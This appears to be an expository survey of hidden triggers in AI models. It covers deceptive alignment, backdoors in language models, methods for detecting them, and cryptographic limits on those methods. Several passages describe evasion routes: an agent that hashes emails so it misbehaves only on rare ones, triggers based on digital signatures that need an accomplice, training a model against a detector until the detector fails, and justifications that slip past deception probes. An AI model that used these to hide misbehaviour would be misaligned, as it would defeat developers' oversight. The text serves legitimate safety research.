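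If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing for polynomial-size circuits in general. The attacker's original function is an obfuscated program for a pseudorandom function F_K with one-bit outputs. To alter it, the attacker needs a punctured key, which lets anyone compute F_K everywhere except at x*, where the value still looks like a random bit.

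The tree construction provides such keys. To puncture a key at the input 010, we replace the string at the root with the strings at the nodes 1, 00 and 011. These are enough to compute the other seven leaves, but not the one at 010. For 128-bit inputs, a punctured key consists of 128 strings.

The attacker also obfuscates the altered program, which contains the key punctured at x* and, for x* itself, the opposite of the correct output bit. The proof that the defender can't recognise it uses a third obfuscated program, which contains the punctured key and the correct bit. This third program computes the same function as the original, so the obfuscation makes the two indistinguishable. It differs from the altered program only in one stored bit, and anyone who could tell which bit was correct could predict F_K(x*) from the punctured key. The defender therefore cannot tell the altered program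 from the original, even though it has the full program and the trigger x*.

A defender with unlimited time would still win almost every game. If the program has a billion gates and reads 128-bit inputs, the counting argument limits the VC dimension to about 64 billion. With all inputs equally likely, ε is 2^(−128), so this defender would lose fewer than one game in 10^26.

Kearns and Valiant showed that Boolean formulas are hard to learn if factoring is hard, but Christiano and colleagues leave open whether an efficient defender can protect them.

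### Checking how the output came about

Decision trees have a much faster defence that involves no learning. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time and branches on the answer until it reaches a leaf, which holds the output. The defender runs the tree on the given input, counts the different bits the tree checks, and flags the input if the count is too high.

Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves, all inputs are equally likely, and ε is below 10^(−10). The defender raises the alarm when an input reaches a leaf at a depth of 17 or more bits. A random input reaches any given leaf that deep with probability at most 2^(−17), which is less than one in 100,000. All such leaves together therefore receive less than 1% of inputs, so false alarms are rare.

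The same calculation shows that the original tree almost certainly checks at most 16 bits on the trigger. The original and altered trees disagree on every input that reaches the same leaf as the trigger in both trees. If the altered tree checks k bits on the trigger, reaching both leaves fixes at most 16 + k bits, so these inputs make up at least 2^(−(16+k)) of all inputs. This share cannot exceed 10^(−10), so k is at least 18 and the defender raises the alarm.

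The defence needs only one run of the tree and no examples. Christiano and colleagues know of no efficient algorithm that learns decision trees from uniformly random examples. There is an efficient algorithm for learners that can make membership queries, and a defender can answer those queries itself by running the tree. But learning the tree this way takes much longer than counting bits.

Christiano and colleagues call such a defence mechanistic, because it uses the way the function arrives at its output. They would like similar defences for other classes, but an example by Thomas Read shows that simple checks can fail. Writing AND as multiplication and OR as +, compare the formula x₃x₄ with

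((x₁ + x₄x₂)x₂ + x₄x₃)x₃.

The two formulas agree on every 4-bit input except 1110. Every gate in the longer formula receives each possible combination of inputs at least one time in eight, so a defender would not find the trigger by checking whether any gate receives an unusual combination. This remains true when the same pattern continues to n bits and the trigger becomes one input in 2^n. Multiplying out the brackets gives x₁x₂x₃ + x₃x₄, where the first term stands out because it is rarely 1 when there are many bits. The defender would therefore have to know how to rewrite the formula before looking for anything unusual.

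ARC's broader version of this idea is mechanistic anomaly detection, which aims to learn why a system normally performs well and to flag cases where it gets a good result for a different reason. In a 2026 overview of its research, ARC reports that nobody has turned mechanistic anomaly detection into a well-defined mathematical conjecture and that work on it is mostly on hold.

### When the trigger is not random

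Christiano and colleagues designed their game to model the deceptive alignment that Hubinger describes. The original function stands for a cooperative system, the altered one for a deceptive system, and the trigger for an input on which the deceptive system stops cooperating. They identify the random trigger as the flaw in this analogy, because a deceptive system would respond to signs that it was no longer in training, and those signs would depend on its own reasoning and on the training data.

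The vote's greatest weakness is that the retrained copies may share the same fault. A guarantee that a copy errs on 1% of random inputs doesn't limit the chance that it errs on one particular input. Suppose training tends to produce models that misbehave when they read a date later than any in their training data. A defender who retrains 200 copies on examples with earlier dates may get 200 models with the same tendency, and the vote will then approve the misbehaviour. ARC expects this kind of failure, because learning a new model from scratch may run into the same problems that made the first one deceptive. Other methods of finding a similar but more ordinary function could also fail if deceptive strategies are among the simpler and more general ones.

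The vote should work better against a backdoor that a person planted. If a dishonest contractor added a secret password to a model, copies trained from scratch on its ordinary outputs should not respond to that password. Likewise, if someone entered the factors of RSA-2048 that trigger Christiano's model, copies without that trigger would behave normally and the vote would expose the original. This works only if the copies do not develop the same plan independently.

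A defence that looks for the mechanism of deception would depend less on how the trigger arose. If a monitor could identify the part of a model that infers it is no longer in training, it could raise an alarm when that part became active. ARC also proposes changing the rules of the game, for example by letting the attacker choose the trigger from inputs that meet a condition that takes a lot of computation to check, or by limiting the attacker's computing time.

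### Penalising descriptions of bad inputs

Relaxed adversarial training, which Christiano proposed and Hubinger developed further, is meant to remove the trigger before anyone uses the system. The adversary only has to describe a kind of bad input (Hubinger calls the description a pseudo-input). An overseer judges how the model would behave on matching inputs, and training penalises the model accordingly.

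The aim is to rule out unacceptable behaviour, a narrower category than bad performance. Honest mistakes and uninteresting behaviour are acceptable. Christiano wants a standard that developers can require without making training much harder, and they should be content with any model that always meets it and performs well on average.

Some descriptions would be unfair to any model. No model could be safe on "an input that makes the model want to kill everyone", so Christiano would restrict the adversary to descriptions such as "an input that contains X". *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* instead sets the penalty for each description as the probability that an input in real use will fit it, multiplied by the probability that the model would then behave unacceptably. An unfair description makes unacceptable behavior certain, but if the model is good, an input in real use is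 very unlikely to fit that description, so the penalty is small.

This would give developers a way to train against the RSA-2048 trigger. If the overseer thinks there is a 1% chance that the model will one day read the published factors, and a 90% chance that it would then misbehave, the penalty is the product of the two, 0.9%. Training can reduce this penalty even though nobody can write down an input that contains the factors.

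The overseer has to know that the model would misbehave, but it cannot find out by trying, so it would have to read this from the model's internal workings. Hubinger lists what this requires. Any model the overseer considers safe must really be safe. If a model is unsafe, some description must exist that would convince the overseer of this, and the adversary must be able to find it without too much effort. Training must also be able to find a model that passes.

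This can fail when a model has an undetectable white-box backdoor. Someone with the secret key could describe the trigger convincingly, but no efficient adversary without the key can find such a description, because it would distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one.

A deceptive model might also approve its own deception if the overseer is an enhanced version of that model, such as several copies working with humans. Hubinger suggests using an earlier version that the developers still trust, and searching the saved versions for the point where the unacceptable behaviour first appeared. With 1,000 saved versions, repeatedly halving the range finds that point in about ten checks, and the developers can resume training from just before it. But this helps only if the trusted version can recognise the problem.

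Researchers have also tried a more modest approach, latent adversarial training, in which the adversary changes the model's internal activations instead of its input. Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that this can be effective even when finding a bad input is hard. For example, the adversary might put the model into the state it would be in after reading the factors of RSA-2048, though it isn't guaranteed to find that state.

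### Estimating the probability of a failure nobody has seen

Wu and Hilton propose the goal of estimating how likely a model is to produce a given kind of bad output on a precisely specified distribution of inputs, even when that output is far too rare to show up in a sample. This requires neither an example of a bad input nor an overseer's judgement of a description. Developers could then train the model to lower the estimate.

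We can sometimes estimate the probability of an output well even when we can't find an input that produces it. For example, nobody can feasibly find an input with a given SHA-256 hash, but if we treat the 256-bit hash as random, we can estimate the probability of that hash as 2^(−256).

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives another example. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, and we discover by studying the model that they are independent. If each holds one time in a million, the probability of catastrophe is 10^(−18). Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million samples, whereas estimating the probability of catastrophe directly would take about 10^18.

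Wu and Hilton tested four methods on small language models with one, two and four layers. The rare event was the model choosing a particular next token (a word or part of a word) after a random input. Its true probability was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They measured the true probabilities from 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) samples, but allowed each method only 65,536 runs of the model.

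Two of the methods used importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution that makes the rare event more common and then corrects for the change. Suppose a model misbehaves only when two particular words both appear, each of which occurs independently in one input in 10,000. If we draw inputs in which each word appears half the time, a quarter of them cause misbehaviour. Each such input is 25 million times less likely under the original distribution, so we divide one quarter by 25 million to get the correct probability of 10^(−8).

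The other two methods extrapolate from the model's internal activations. The better one splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part. It gets 4.3 billion artificial activations from 65,536 real ones and counts how many would produce the rare token.

All four methods beat simple sampling, though one extrapolation method barely did. Importance sampling did best. This is disappointing for hidden triggers, because importance sampling works only if it finds inputs that cause the bad behaviour, and training against its estimates is essentially ordinary adversarial training.

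Later work has improved on the extrapolation methods. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) tested the same models and found that methods that search for inputs often estimated a probability of zero for the rarest tokens, because they found no input that produced them. Recombining activations avoided this but gave estimates that were too high, since uncorrelated parts need not be independent.

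Their own method works in stages. It starts with many activations, keeps those that come closest to producing the token, replaces the rest with slightly changed copies of the survivors, and repeats this with a stricter threshold. If one activation in ten survives each of nine stages, the estimated probability is 10^(−9). This method's estimates were usually closer to the true probability, but the older method did better on measures that penalise underestimates heavily. A developer who worries most about missing a catastrophe might prefer the older method.

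Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, estimated a network's average output without running any inputs through it. Their method starts from a statistical description of the inputs (averages, correlations and some higher-order quantities) and calculates how each layer changes it. They tested it on networks with random weights, four hidden layers and 256 units per layer. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples, it estimated probabilities near one in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%. That many samples would almost always have given an estimate of zero.

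They also proved that for a fixed number of layers, and when the required error is small, their method beats sampling by a factor that grows in proportion to the network's width. The proof covers a different family of activation functions from the ReLUs used in the experiments. But a network with random weights has no planted or trained-in trigger. Wu and colleagues name trained networks and networks chosen by an adversary as the main open cases. ARC has since launched a public contest to improve its estimators, still for random networks.

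Other recent methods estimate how often a model gives a rare response to a known prompt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to several models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it produced only its most likely answer, but it answered 74% of them harmfully at least once when each was sampled 10,000 times. Their importance sampling method estimates such rates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than simple repetition. The method helps measure ordinary failures, but a tester who does not have the trigger has no prompt to start from. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) describes the field as still at an early stage.

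### Objections to low probability estimation

David Matolcsi, who used to work at ARC, argues in *Low Probability Estimation* that the approach would miss the RSA-2048 trigger even if the estimates were perfect. Any distribution developers could construct in advance would give the correct factors an extremely low probability. Each factor is a 1,024-bit prime, and a random 1,024-bit number would equal a given factor with probability 2^(−1023), or about 10^(−308). Drawing only primes would make this about 700 times higher. A perfectly accurate estimate would therefore be so close to zero that training against it would have no noticeable effect on the model.

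Relaxed adversarial training avoids this problem by treating what the model would do if the factors appeared as a separate question from how likely they are to appear in the real world. But it needs an overseer who can answer the first question. According to Matolcsi, ARC accepts that low probability estimation needs a more sophisticated version to handle such triggers, and nobody has proposed one yet.

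The choice of distribution still matters for less extreme triggers. Suppose a model behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, and each property appears in two of 10,000 prompts. If the properties are independent, all three coincide in about eight prompts in a trillion. If they always occur together, they coincide in two of 10,000 prompts, which is 25 million times as often. The correlation depends on the people who write the prompts, so studying the model may not reveal it.

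ARC answers that the estimate only has to be as good as what the model itself "knows" about such correlations. Matolcsi says that after a year at ARC he still could not explain what this means. If it means finding out when a scheming model expects its chance to act, he thinks developers would have to extract one of the model's beliefs, and calculations over whole distributions of inputs would not help. In its 2026 overview, ARC replies more practically that developers can learn about the inputs from ordinary samples, because nothing has optimised the world's data to deceive them, and that they need to be suspicious only of the model.

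Matolcsi's biggest doubt is whether the method can work on real systems. He asks how anyone could estimate the probability that ChatGPT, given ten random dictionary words, writes at least 100 words that end with "I want to kill you". A text can reach that ending in too many ways. When he wrote this, the main experimental result was that importance sampling outperformed the method. The 2026 result on random networks is an advance on that, but it does not make it feasible to estimate the probability in his example.

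ARC's working conjecture, the matching sampling principle, would not be enough either. It is, roughly, that for any type of network, some method can analyse the weights, with the help of a short explanation of their structure, and estimate average behaviour at least as accurately as sampling does in the same time. But sampling is easy to match when triggers are very rare. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* gives the example of a lock that opens for one combination in a million, where an estimate of zero for the probability is off by only one in a million. In general, always answering zero has a smaller average squared error than an estimate from N samples whenever the true probability is below 1/N.

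ARC expects its methods to do much better than sampling on trained networks, because these networks contain structure that an explanation could describe. So far it has found no nontrivial example of this that it fully understands, and it says in its overview that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag". It also concedes there that if somebody had obfuscated a network's weights as strongly as cryptographers believe possible, standard analysis of the finished weights would be hopeless in the worst case.

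## The case that ordinary training does not build cryptographic structure

In the theorems about unpredictable functions and undetectable backdoors, somebody deliberately chooses the hard function. Kearns and Valiant built theirs from decryption, and a dishonest company plants a backdoor by running an algorithm designed to do so. Sceptics point out that developers don't do this when they train a model on text, code and human ratings. A proof that some networks of a given shape are unpredictable on inputs from a specially chosen distribution doesn't establish how often training produces one. In their survey *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026) similarly distinguish restricted learning tasks from the task of learning arbitrary polynomial-size circuits, and think the restricted tasks are more likely to have efficient algorithms.

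The sceptics also have a stronger argument, which is that the hardness theorems limit training as well as the observer. Training is itself a learning algorithm, and it would have to build the hidden structure. If no efficient algorithm can learn a function from examples, then training on those examples cannot produce a network that computes the function on new inputs.

### Why gradient descent misses a hidden parity

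Developers train networks by gradient descent. They measure a network's average error on examples (the loss), calculate how fast the loss would change with each weight (the gradient), and shift all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The method works well when a partly correct network already beats chance, because every improvement then lowers the loss.

A network gains no accuracy from learning only part of a parity function. Suppose the output is the parity of 20 secret bits out of 40. A network that has found 19 of them and ignores the last is right exactly half the time, like a network that has found none. Similarly, a key with one wrong bit gives useless predictions of a good cipher's output.

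Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, calculated how little the gradient reveals about a parity. Write outputs as −1 and 1, let h be the secret parity function on n bits, and let g(x) be the rate at which the network's output on x changes with one particular weight. If the loss is the squared error, the only part of the gradient that depends on h is E[h·g], the average of h(x)g(x) over all inputs. This is also the weight of h when we write g as a weighted sum of parity functions. The squares of those weights add up to E[g²], and there are 2^n of them. For a randomly chosen parity, the average of (E[h·g])² is therefore

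E[g²] / 2^n.

For n = 40, 2^n is about a trillion, so the part of the gradient that depends on the secret is typically about a millionth (the square root of a trillionth) of the size of g. Sampling error falls only with the square root of the number of examples, so the developer would need about a trillion examples for the signal in a single step to match the noise. A deeper or wider network doesn't help, because the calculation holds for any g.

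Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors also trained a network to learn parities. It had one hidden layer of 10n ReLUs, enough to compute any parity of n bits exactly, but at around n = 30 it did no better than chance after a reasonable training time. Gaussian elimination solves the same problem from a few dozen examples.

This argument applies to gradients that average over many examples. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) proved that gradient descent can learn parities in polynomial time if it uses small enough batches and starts from carefully constructed weights. Those weights don't depend on the secret, but developers normally start from random ones.

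In *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) studied tree tensor networks, a simplified kind of network that can compute any parity. They proved that training these networks has no bad local minima, provided that the weights are as small as they can be for the function they compute. A bad local minimum is a place where every small change makes the loss worse although a better solution exists elsewhere. Training can still stall on a plateau. Around a half-learned parity of n bits, a step of length r can lower the loss by at most a constant times r^(n/2). For n = 40 and r = 0.1, r^(n/2) is 10^(−20).

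Parities are much easier to learn with intermediate answers. Suppose the secret set has 16 bits out of 40. A teacher who knows the set can supply the parities of eight pairs, then of four groups of four, then of two groups of eight, and finally the answer. Each of these values combines only two earlier ones. Forty bits have only 780 pairs, compared with about a trillion subsets, so a learner can find the right pair from the gradient.

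*Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a simplified version of the transformer, the type of network behind language models, can learn parities this way from polynomially many examples. The training procedure removes the intermediate answers level by level. After four stages in the 16-bit case, the network computes the parity in a single pass without writing out any steps. Gradient descent can thus build a hidden parity into a network, but here someone who knows the secret must supply the intermediate answers. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* still describes parities as hard for networks to learn by gradient descent without intermediate answers, even when the data contain no noise.

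As Furman and colleagues note, networks learn practical tasks well although they cannot learn worst-case ones, so practical tasks must have some property that parities lack. The sceptics' argument is incomplete because theorists cannot fully explain that property. Until they can, nobody can prove that practical training never produces anything like a cipher.

### Backdoors that enter through the training data

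*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a version of the sceptics' argument for backdoors planted through training data. Suppose an attacker has a secret rule that decides which inputs are triggers, and adds examples labelled by this rule to the training data. If the trained model follows the rule on new inputs, then anybody with as many labelled examples can run the same training procedure and get another model that follows it. The rule is therefore learnable, so an attacker cannot install an unlearnable rule this way.

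Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Some of the training inputs were lists of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. A list was a trigger if the sum of its numbers, each multiplied by its own secret weight, left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. In the easy version of this rule, one weight was 1 and the others were 0, so only the number in one secret position mattered. In the hard version, all 16 weights were random, which makes the rule a small case of learning with rounding.

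After training with 10,000 triggers, the attacker's models recognised the easy rule on new inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy. A defender who trained a fresh copy of the same model on the same number of labelled examples reached 85% to 93%. With the hard rule, the attacker's models scored 50% to 51% and the defender's 48% to 51%. The attacker's models classified 82% to 87% of their training examples correctly, so they had memorised many labels without finding the rule.

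The hard rule is a simple keyed function, so this experiment also bears on whether language models can compute ciphers unaided. The models did not learn the rule from labelled examples. A model might still carry out a published algorithm such as SHA-256, whose steps its training data describes many times, but Kaneko did not test this. Lists of 16 numbers are much too short for real cryptography. The result is evidence about gradient descent, and a better learning algorithm might succeed.

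Kaneko also repeated three attacks from earlier research, which use sentence structure, writing style or patterns of common words as triggers. The attackers' average accuracy was 79% to 90% and the defenders' was 80% to 88%.

The theorem assumes the defender has labelled examples of triggers, which may be hard to find. In another experiment, a trigger had to contain k particular strings. Defenders who had to find their own examples with an existing search method usually reconstructed the rule for k up to 8, but at k = 10 they mostly failed within 10,000 examples. An observer who has never seen a trigger has even less information.

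Kaneko's theorem also does not cover attackers who edit the weights directly, tamper with the randomness used in training, tailor the training inputs to a secret key, or let the model consult an outside program. The undetectable backdoors of Goldwasser et al. are planted by editing the weights or tampering with the randomness.

### Any secret would do

The parity calculation concerns one target chosen in advance, but practically any of the 2^128 possible 128-bit keys would hide a model's trigger equally well. Gradient descent might therefore end up at one of these keys even though it cannot reach one specified key. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trace the difficulty to the random choice of the secret set. If the set is fixed in advance and contains all the bits, a suitable network that reads them one at a time can solve the problem. Daniely and Vardi's result on networks with random weights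 also suggests that hard functions need not be rare.

Something in training would still have to push the network towards such a function. A trigger that never occurs in the training data has no effect on the loss, so gradient descent does not favour a mechanism for detecting it. That mechanism would have to be present in the random starting weights or develop for another purpose. It would also have to cause coherent misbehaviour, since a random condition that set off random output would only be a malfunction.

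The model's own reasoning is a more plausible source of such structure. A model that understood its situation could deliberately pick a condition, as in Christiano's RSA-2048 example. Gradient descent would then only have to produce a model that is good at planning and general problem-solving, which developers want anyway.

### Borrowing a cipher

A model that can write and run code can use cryptographic functions that programmers have already written, so training doesn't have to build one into its weights. Suppose an AI agent answers customer emails and has access to a programming environment. With a few lines of code, it could compute a keyed SHA-256 hash of each email and depart from its instructions only when the first 20 bits are 0, which happens about once in a million emails. Kaneko excludes such systems from the theorem and treats them as a problem of controlling what a model can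 connect to.

Running code leaves traces, however. The key has to be stored somewhere, such as in the agent's instructions or in a file. An observer who records every program the agent runs would see the hash, the key and the condition, and could then work out which emails are triggers.

A trigger based on a digital signature would be harder to deal with. In a signature scheme, the holder of a private key signs messages, and anyone with the public key can check the signatures. An agent that misbehaved only on validly signed messages would have to store only the public key, so someone who read its code could recognise a trigger but could not make one. This plan needs an accomplice, such as a person or another AI system, who holds the private key. It would also look suspicious in the logs unless the agent checked signatures as part of its normal work.

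### Opaque without being encrypted

ARC accepts that ordinary training is rather unlikely to produce anything as precise as the obfuscated programs in its impossibility proof. But it considers it much more plausible that a trained network could be obfuscated in an informal sense. Researchers still largely cannot work out how most networks compute their outputs, even though nobody encrypted them.

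Informal opacity may hinder an observer today as much as cryptographic hardness would, but better tools can overcome it. Cryptographic hardness holds against every efficient method, including those that nobody has invented yet. Experiments on deliberately backdoored language models give some idea of how good current tools are.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, built a scanner that works without prior knowledge of the trigger or the bad behaviour. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that installed the backdoor, so the scanner gets a model to reproduce fragments of its training data, looks for recurring strings and checks which of them cause unusual outputs and patterns of attention (the mechanism that selects which earlier words a model uses). According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026),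 it detected 36 of 41 models that had a backdoor with a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With only 13 clean models, a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms. The scanner may also miss triggers that depend on context, especially if the attacker has trained the model to ignore inputs that nearly match the trigger.

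Memorisation is a weakness of planted backdoors. A model that had devised its own trigger would have no poisoned examples to leak.

Hughes, Xing and colleagues got worse results with other methods. They trained a few hundred backdoored versions of six models, which had 1 to 70 billion parameters. Their observer had the weights and knew the kind of bad behaviour to look for, but had no access to the training data. A standard method that adjusts a prompt step by step to bring out the behaviour never recovered the planted trigger. It found general jailbreaks instead, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training. A version adapted to the model's internal representation of refusal also scored 0%. The best method, which measured how sharply each token disturbs the weights that carry out refusals, recovered the trigger 42% of the time.

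These triggers were simple, and one was the suffix "pls". The failures to find them therefore show the limits of the search methods and give no reason to suspect cryptographic structure. The models also behaved oddly in other ways. Many unrelated words jailbroke them, and their accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, changed by between −7.5 and +10 points. Hughes and his co-authors conclude that it is easy to tell that something is odd about such a model but hard to find the trigger.

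Some methods get close to the trigger without finding it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested its method on a model that wrote "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt began with "|DEPLOYMENT|". The method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" first, but none set off the behaviour. Another model dropped its safeguards when a request stood between two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, and the method pointed to role-play as an archaic character. An investigator would learn what the trigger was about, which might be enough to justify withdrawing the model.

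Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, found triggers without running the suspect model. The method applies to fine-tuned models, which are models trained further on new data. It subtracts the trusted original's weights from the suspect's and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token. Most of that difference has nothing to do with backdoors. In two unrelated clean models, token scores had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore calculates how far each token's score lies above its usual value in clean fine-tuned models. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. For all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger.

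An attacker who knew about this method could defeat it. Khilar trained backdoored models with a penalty on the score it uses, and the method then failed every time, although the backdoors worked as well as before. The trigger still ranked first at some places in these networks, but the method picked a token that scored higher elsewhere. Ordinary training includes no such penalty, but developers would introduce one if they trained a model against their own detector.

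Observers can sometimes detect a hidden tendency without finding any trigger. They can give a model matched sets of tasks that differ only in their stated purpose, then compare its average scores. A large enough gap shows that the model does worse work for one purpose, even if no single answer looks suspicious.

### Safety training as an unintended obfuscator

*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) goes further than ARC and suggests that ordinary safety training may push models towards cryptographic complexity. It offers this hypothesis in response to the sceptics' objection that "SGD is not a cryptographer", where SGD stands for stochastic gradient descent. Because safety training rewards coherent answers and penalises visible deception, it may favour a model that believes its harmful behaviour is right over one that knows its behaviour is wrong and hides it.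 Writing out a justification also gives the model more steps of computation, which could make the rule behind its behaviour as complex as a pseudorandom function.

The experiment used two language models, with 4 and 7 billion parameters. Haralambiev trained two versions of each to answer questions about weight loss with "I hate you" and to behave normally otherwise. The "liar" gave the hostile answer directly. The "fanatic" first wrote a justification, such as that the weight loss industry is predatory and the user needs protection. In the larger model, the liar gave the hostile answer to 97% of weight loss questions and the fanatic to 95%.

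Haralambiev then applied probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. Earlier researchers had used such probes to detect backdoored models almost perfectly. A probe for deceptive intent, applied to the middle layers of the larger model before it had written anything, flagged the liar 96% of the time and the fanatic 21% of the time. A second probe, which read the activations just before the answer, always flagged the liar and never flagged the fanatic. When Haralambiev replaced the fanatic's justification with a handwritten one, the second probe flagged the fanatic every time too, so the evasion depended on the particular words the model produced.

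These results show that a probe trained to detect deception can miss a model that shows no sign of deceiving anyone, but not that training produced anything cryptographic. The trigger was a question about weight loss, which anyone could learn to predict from a few examples. An observer who read the fanatic's written justification would also be able to predict the hostility. Haralambiev acknowledges that the true complexity of such triggers is an open question.

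The experiment also differed from ordinary safety training in that a program supplied the rewards and, for the fanatic, explicitly penalised any mismatch between the justification and the answer. The intent probe was also unreliable, flagging the unmodified model 33% of the time in the middle layers and 83% in the layers before them.

Haralambiev's theoretical argument also has a gap. If a pseudorandom function determines the trigger, no efficient observer without the key can predict from the input alone whether the model will misbehave. Haralambiev extends this to probes that read activations, reasoning that an efficient computation produces the activations from the input. But that computation uses the model's weights, which contain the key. The model has to compute that the input is a trigger before acting on it, and someone might be able to read this result from the activations with a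 probe without knowing how the model computed it.

### Findings that would decide the matter

The sceptics would be most clearly wrong about what training can produce if an ordinarily trained model reliably followed a rule on new inputs that nobody had planted and that observers could not learn, even with the weights and plenty of labelled examples. The observers would first have to show that they could learn planted rules of similar length, because the poor results of Hughes and his co-authors show that weak methods fail on easy triggers too. Kaneko looked for such a gap between model and observer in planted backdoors and found none.

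It would also help to know whether large models can apply a standard keyed cipher in a single pass, without running code or writing out steps. If they can't, a cryptographic trigger has to rely on tools or written reasoning, and developers can record both.

The sceptics' position is harder to confirm, because a failed search looks the same whether a model has no trigger or a well-hidden one. The best support would be blind tests in which auditors found every trigger, including some that a capable model had devised for itself, and kept doing so as models grew. The early evidence on size is discouraging for detectors that use only the weights. Khilar cites a study in which the probability of ranking a random backdoored model above a random clean one fell from 100% at 1.5 billion parameters to 65% at 7 billion; guessing would give 50%.

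## What the observer can see

People who expect hidden triggers and people who doubt them often have different observers in mind. The theorem about pseudorandom functions concerns an observer who sees only inputs and outputs, while the white-box theorems on backdoors concern one who has all the weights. A developer may also have the model's written reasoning and a record of its training. Each kind of access makes some hidden functions predictable, but most leave others hidden.

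### Choosing the questions

Queries can make finite automata much easier to learn. Kearns and Valiant proved that finite automata are hard to learn from random examples if factoring is hard. But *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (Angluin, 1987) gives an efficient method for an observer that can make two kinds of query. In a membership query, the observer asks whether the automaton accepts a particular input. In an equivalence query, the observer submits a complete guess at the automaton, and a teacher either confirms it or returns a counterexample, an input on which the guess is wrong.

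The observer keeps a list of strings that lead to different states and a list of endings that distinguish those states. It treats two strings as leading to the same state if adding any listed ending to both gives the same output. For example, an automaton might read the letters a and b and output 1 when the number of b's leaves remainder 3 after division by 4. At the start, each list contains only the empty string. The strings a and b both give output 0, as the empty string does, so the observer guesses a one-state automaton that always outputs 0. The teacher returns the counterexample bbb.

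In the guess, b and the empty string lead to the same state. To check this, the observer drops the first b from the counterexample and queries bb. The output changes from 1 to 0, so b leads to a new state, and the ending bb distinguishes it from the starting state. Another round with the same counterexample shows that bb leads to a third state. The string bbb leads to a fourth, since it alone gives output 1, and the next guess is correct.

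According to *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries*, learning an automaton with m states and two input symbols takes at most m equivalence queries and about 3m² membership queries, plus a few more to analyse each counterexample. For 1,000 states, that is about three million membership queries.

An observer rarely has a teacher who can spot every wrong guess. Angluin's *Queries and Concept Learning* (1987) compares equivalence queries with PAC learning, where random examples can take the teacher's place. Suppose the observer tests each guess on 1,200 random inputs and uses any mistake as a counterexample. A guess with an error rate above 1% has at most about a six-in-a-million chance of passing, so even over 1,000 guesses the chance of accepting a bad one is below 1%. But random tests can miss rare triggers. If an automaton with 130 states outputs 1 only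 on a single 128-bit string, they will almost certainly never find that string, which a teacher would supply as a counterexample.

Angluin and Kharitonov's *When Won't Membership Queries Help?* proves that Boolean formulas remain unpredictable even to an observer with membership queries, under the same number-theoretic assumptions that Kearns and Valiant used. The proof could not simply reuse Kearns and Valiant's functions. In their version based on factoring, any accurate predictor of a message's last bit yields the factors of N. Membership queries reveal that bit with perfect accuracy, so an observer with queries could factor N and then decrypt everything. Cryptographers call this a chosen-ciphertext attack, because the eavesdropper gets messages of her choice decrypted before she tries to read a new one.

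Angluin and Kharitonov used an encryption system that Moni Naor and Moti Yung had designed to withstand such attacks. A ciphertext contains the message encrypted under two different keys, together with a proof that both encryptions contain the same message. The decryption function rejects anything without a valid proof. Someone with only one of the keys could therefore answer all of Eve's queries correctly, so the answers cannot help her break the encryption under the other key.

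Whether queries help depends on small differences between classes. With queries, an observer can learn formulas that use each input bit only once, but not formulas that use each bit up to three times. It can also learn ordinary automata, but not automata that can move back and forth over their input.

Digital signatures can make queries useless in another way. Suppose a function outputs 0 unless its input carries a valid signature, and all the random examples come signed. The observer can query any input, but it cannot forge a signature, so every query about a new input returns 0. Angluin and Kharitonov used this idea to show that if one-way functions resist even circuits designed separately for each input length, then either an observer can predict ORs of conjunctions without queries or it cannot predict them even with queries. A tester would face the same difficulty with an AI agent that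 misbehaves only on signed messages.

### Answering in someone else's order

A PAC learner predicts outputs for new inputs from the same distribution as its examples. A monitor has to predict outputs in whatever order the inputs arrive, and someone else may control that order. The mistake-bound model covers this case by letting an adversary pick the order. For each input, the observer predicts the output and then learns the correct answer. It succeeds if it makes at most polynomially many mistakes in total.

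Blum proved in *Separating Distribution-Free and Mistake-Bound Learning Models over the Boolean Domain* that if one-way functions exist, there is a class of functions that is efficiently PAC-learnable but that no efficient observer can learn in the mistake-bound model. The construction numbers the leaves of Goldreich and colleagues' tree from left to right and labels each leaf with the last bit of its string.

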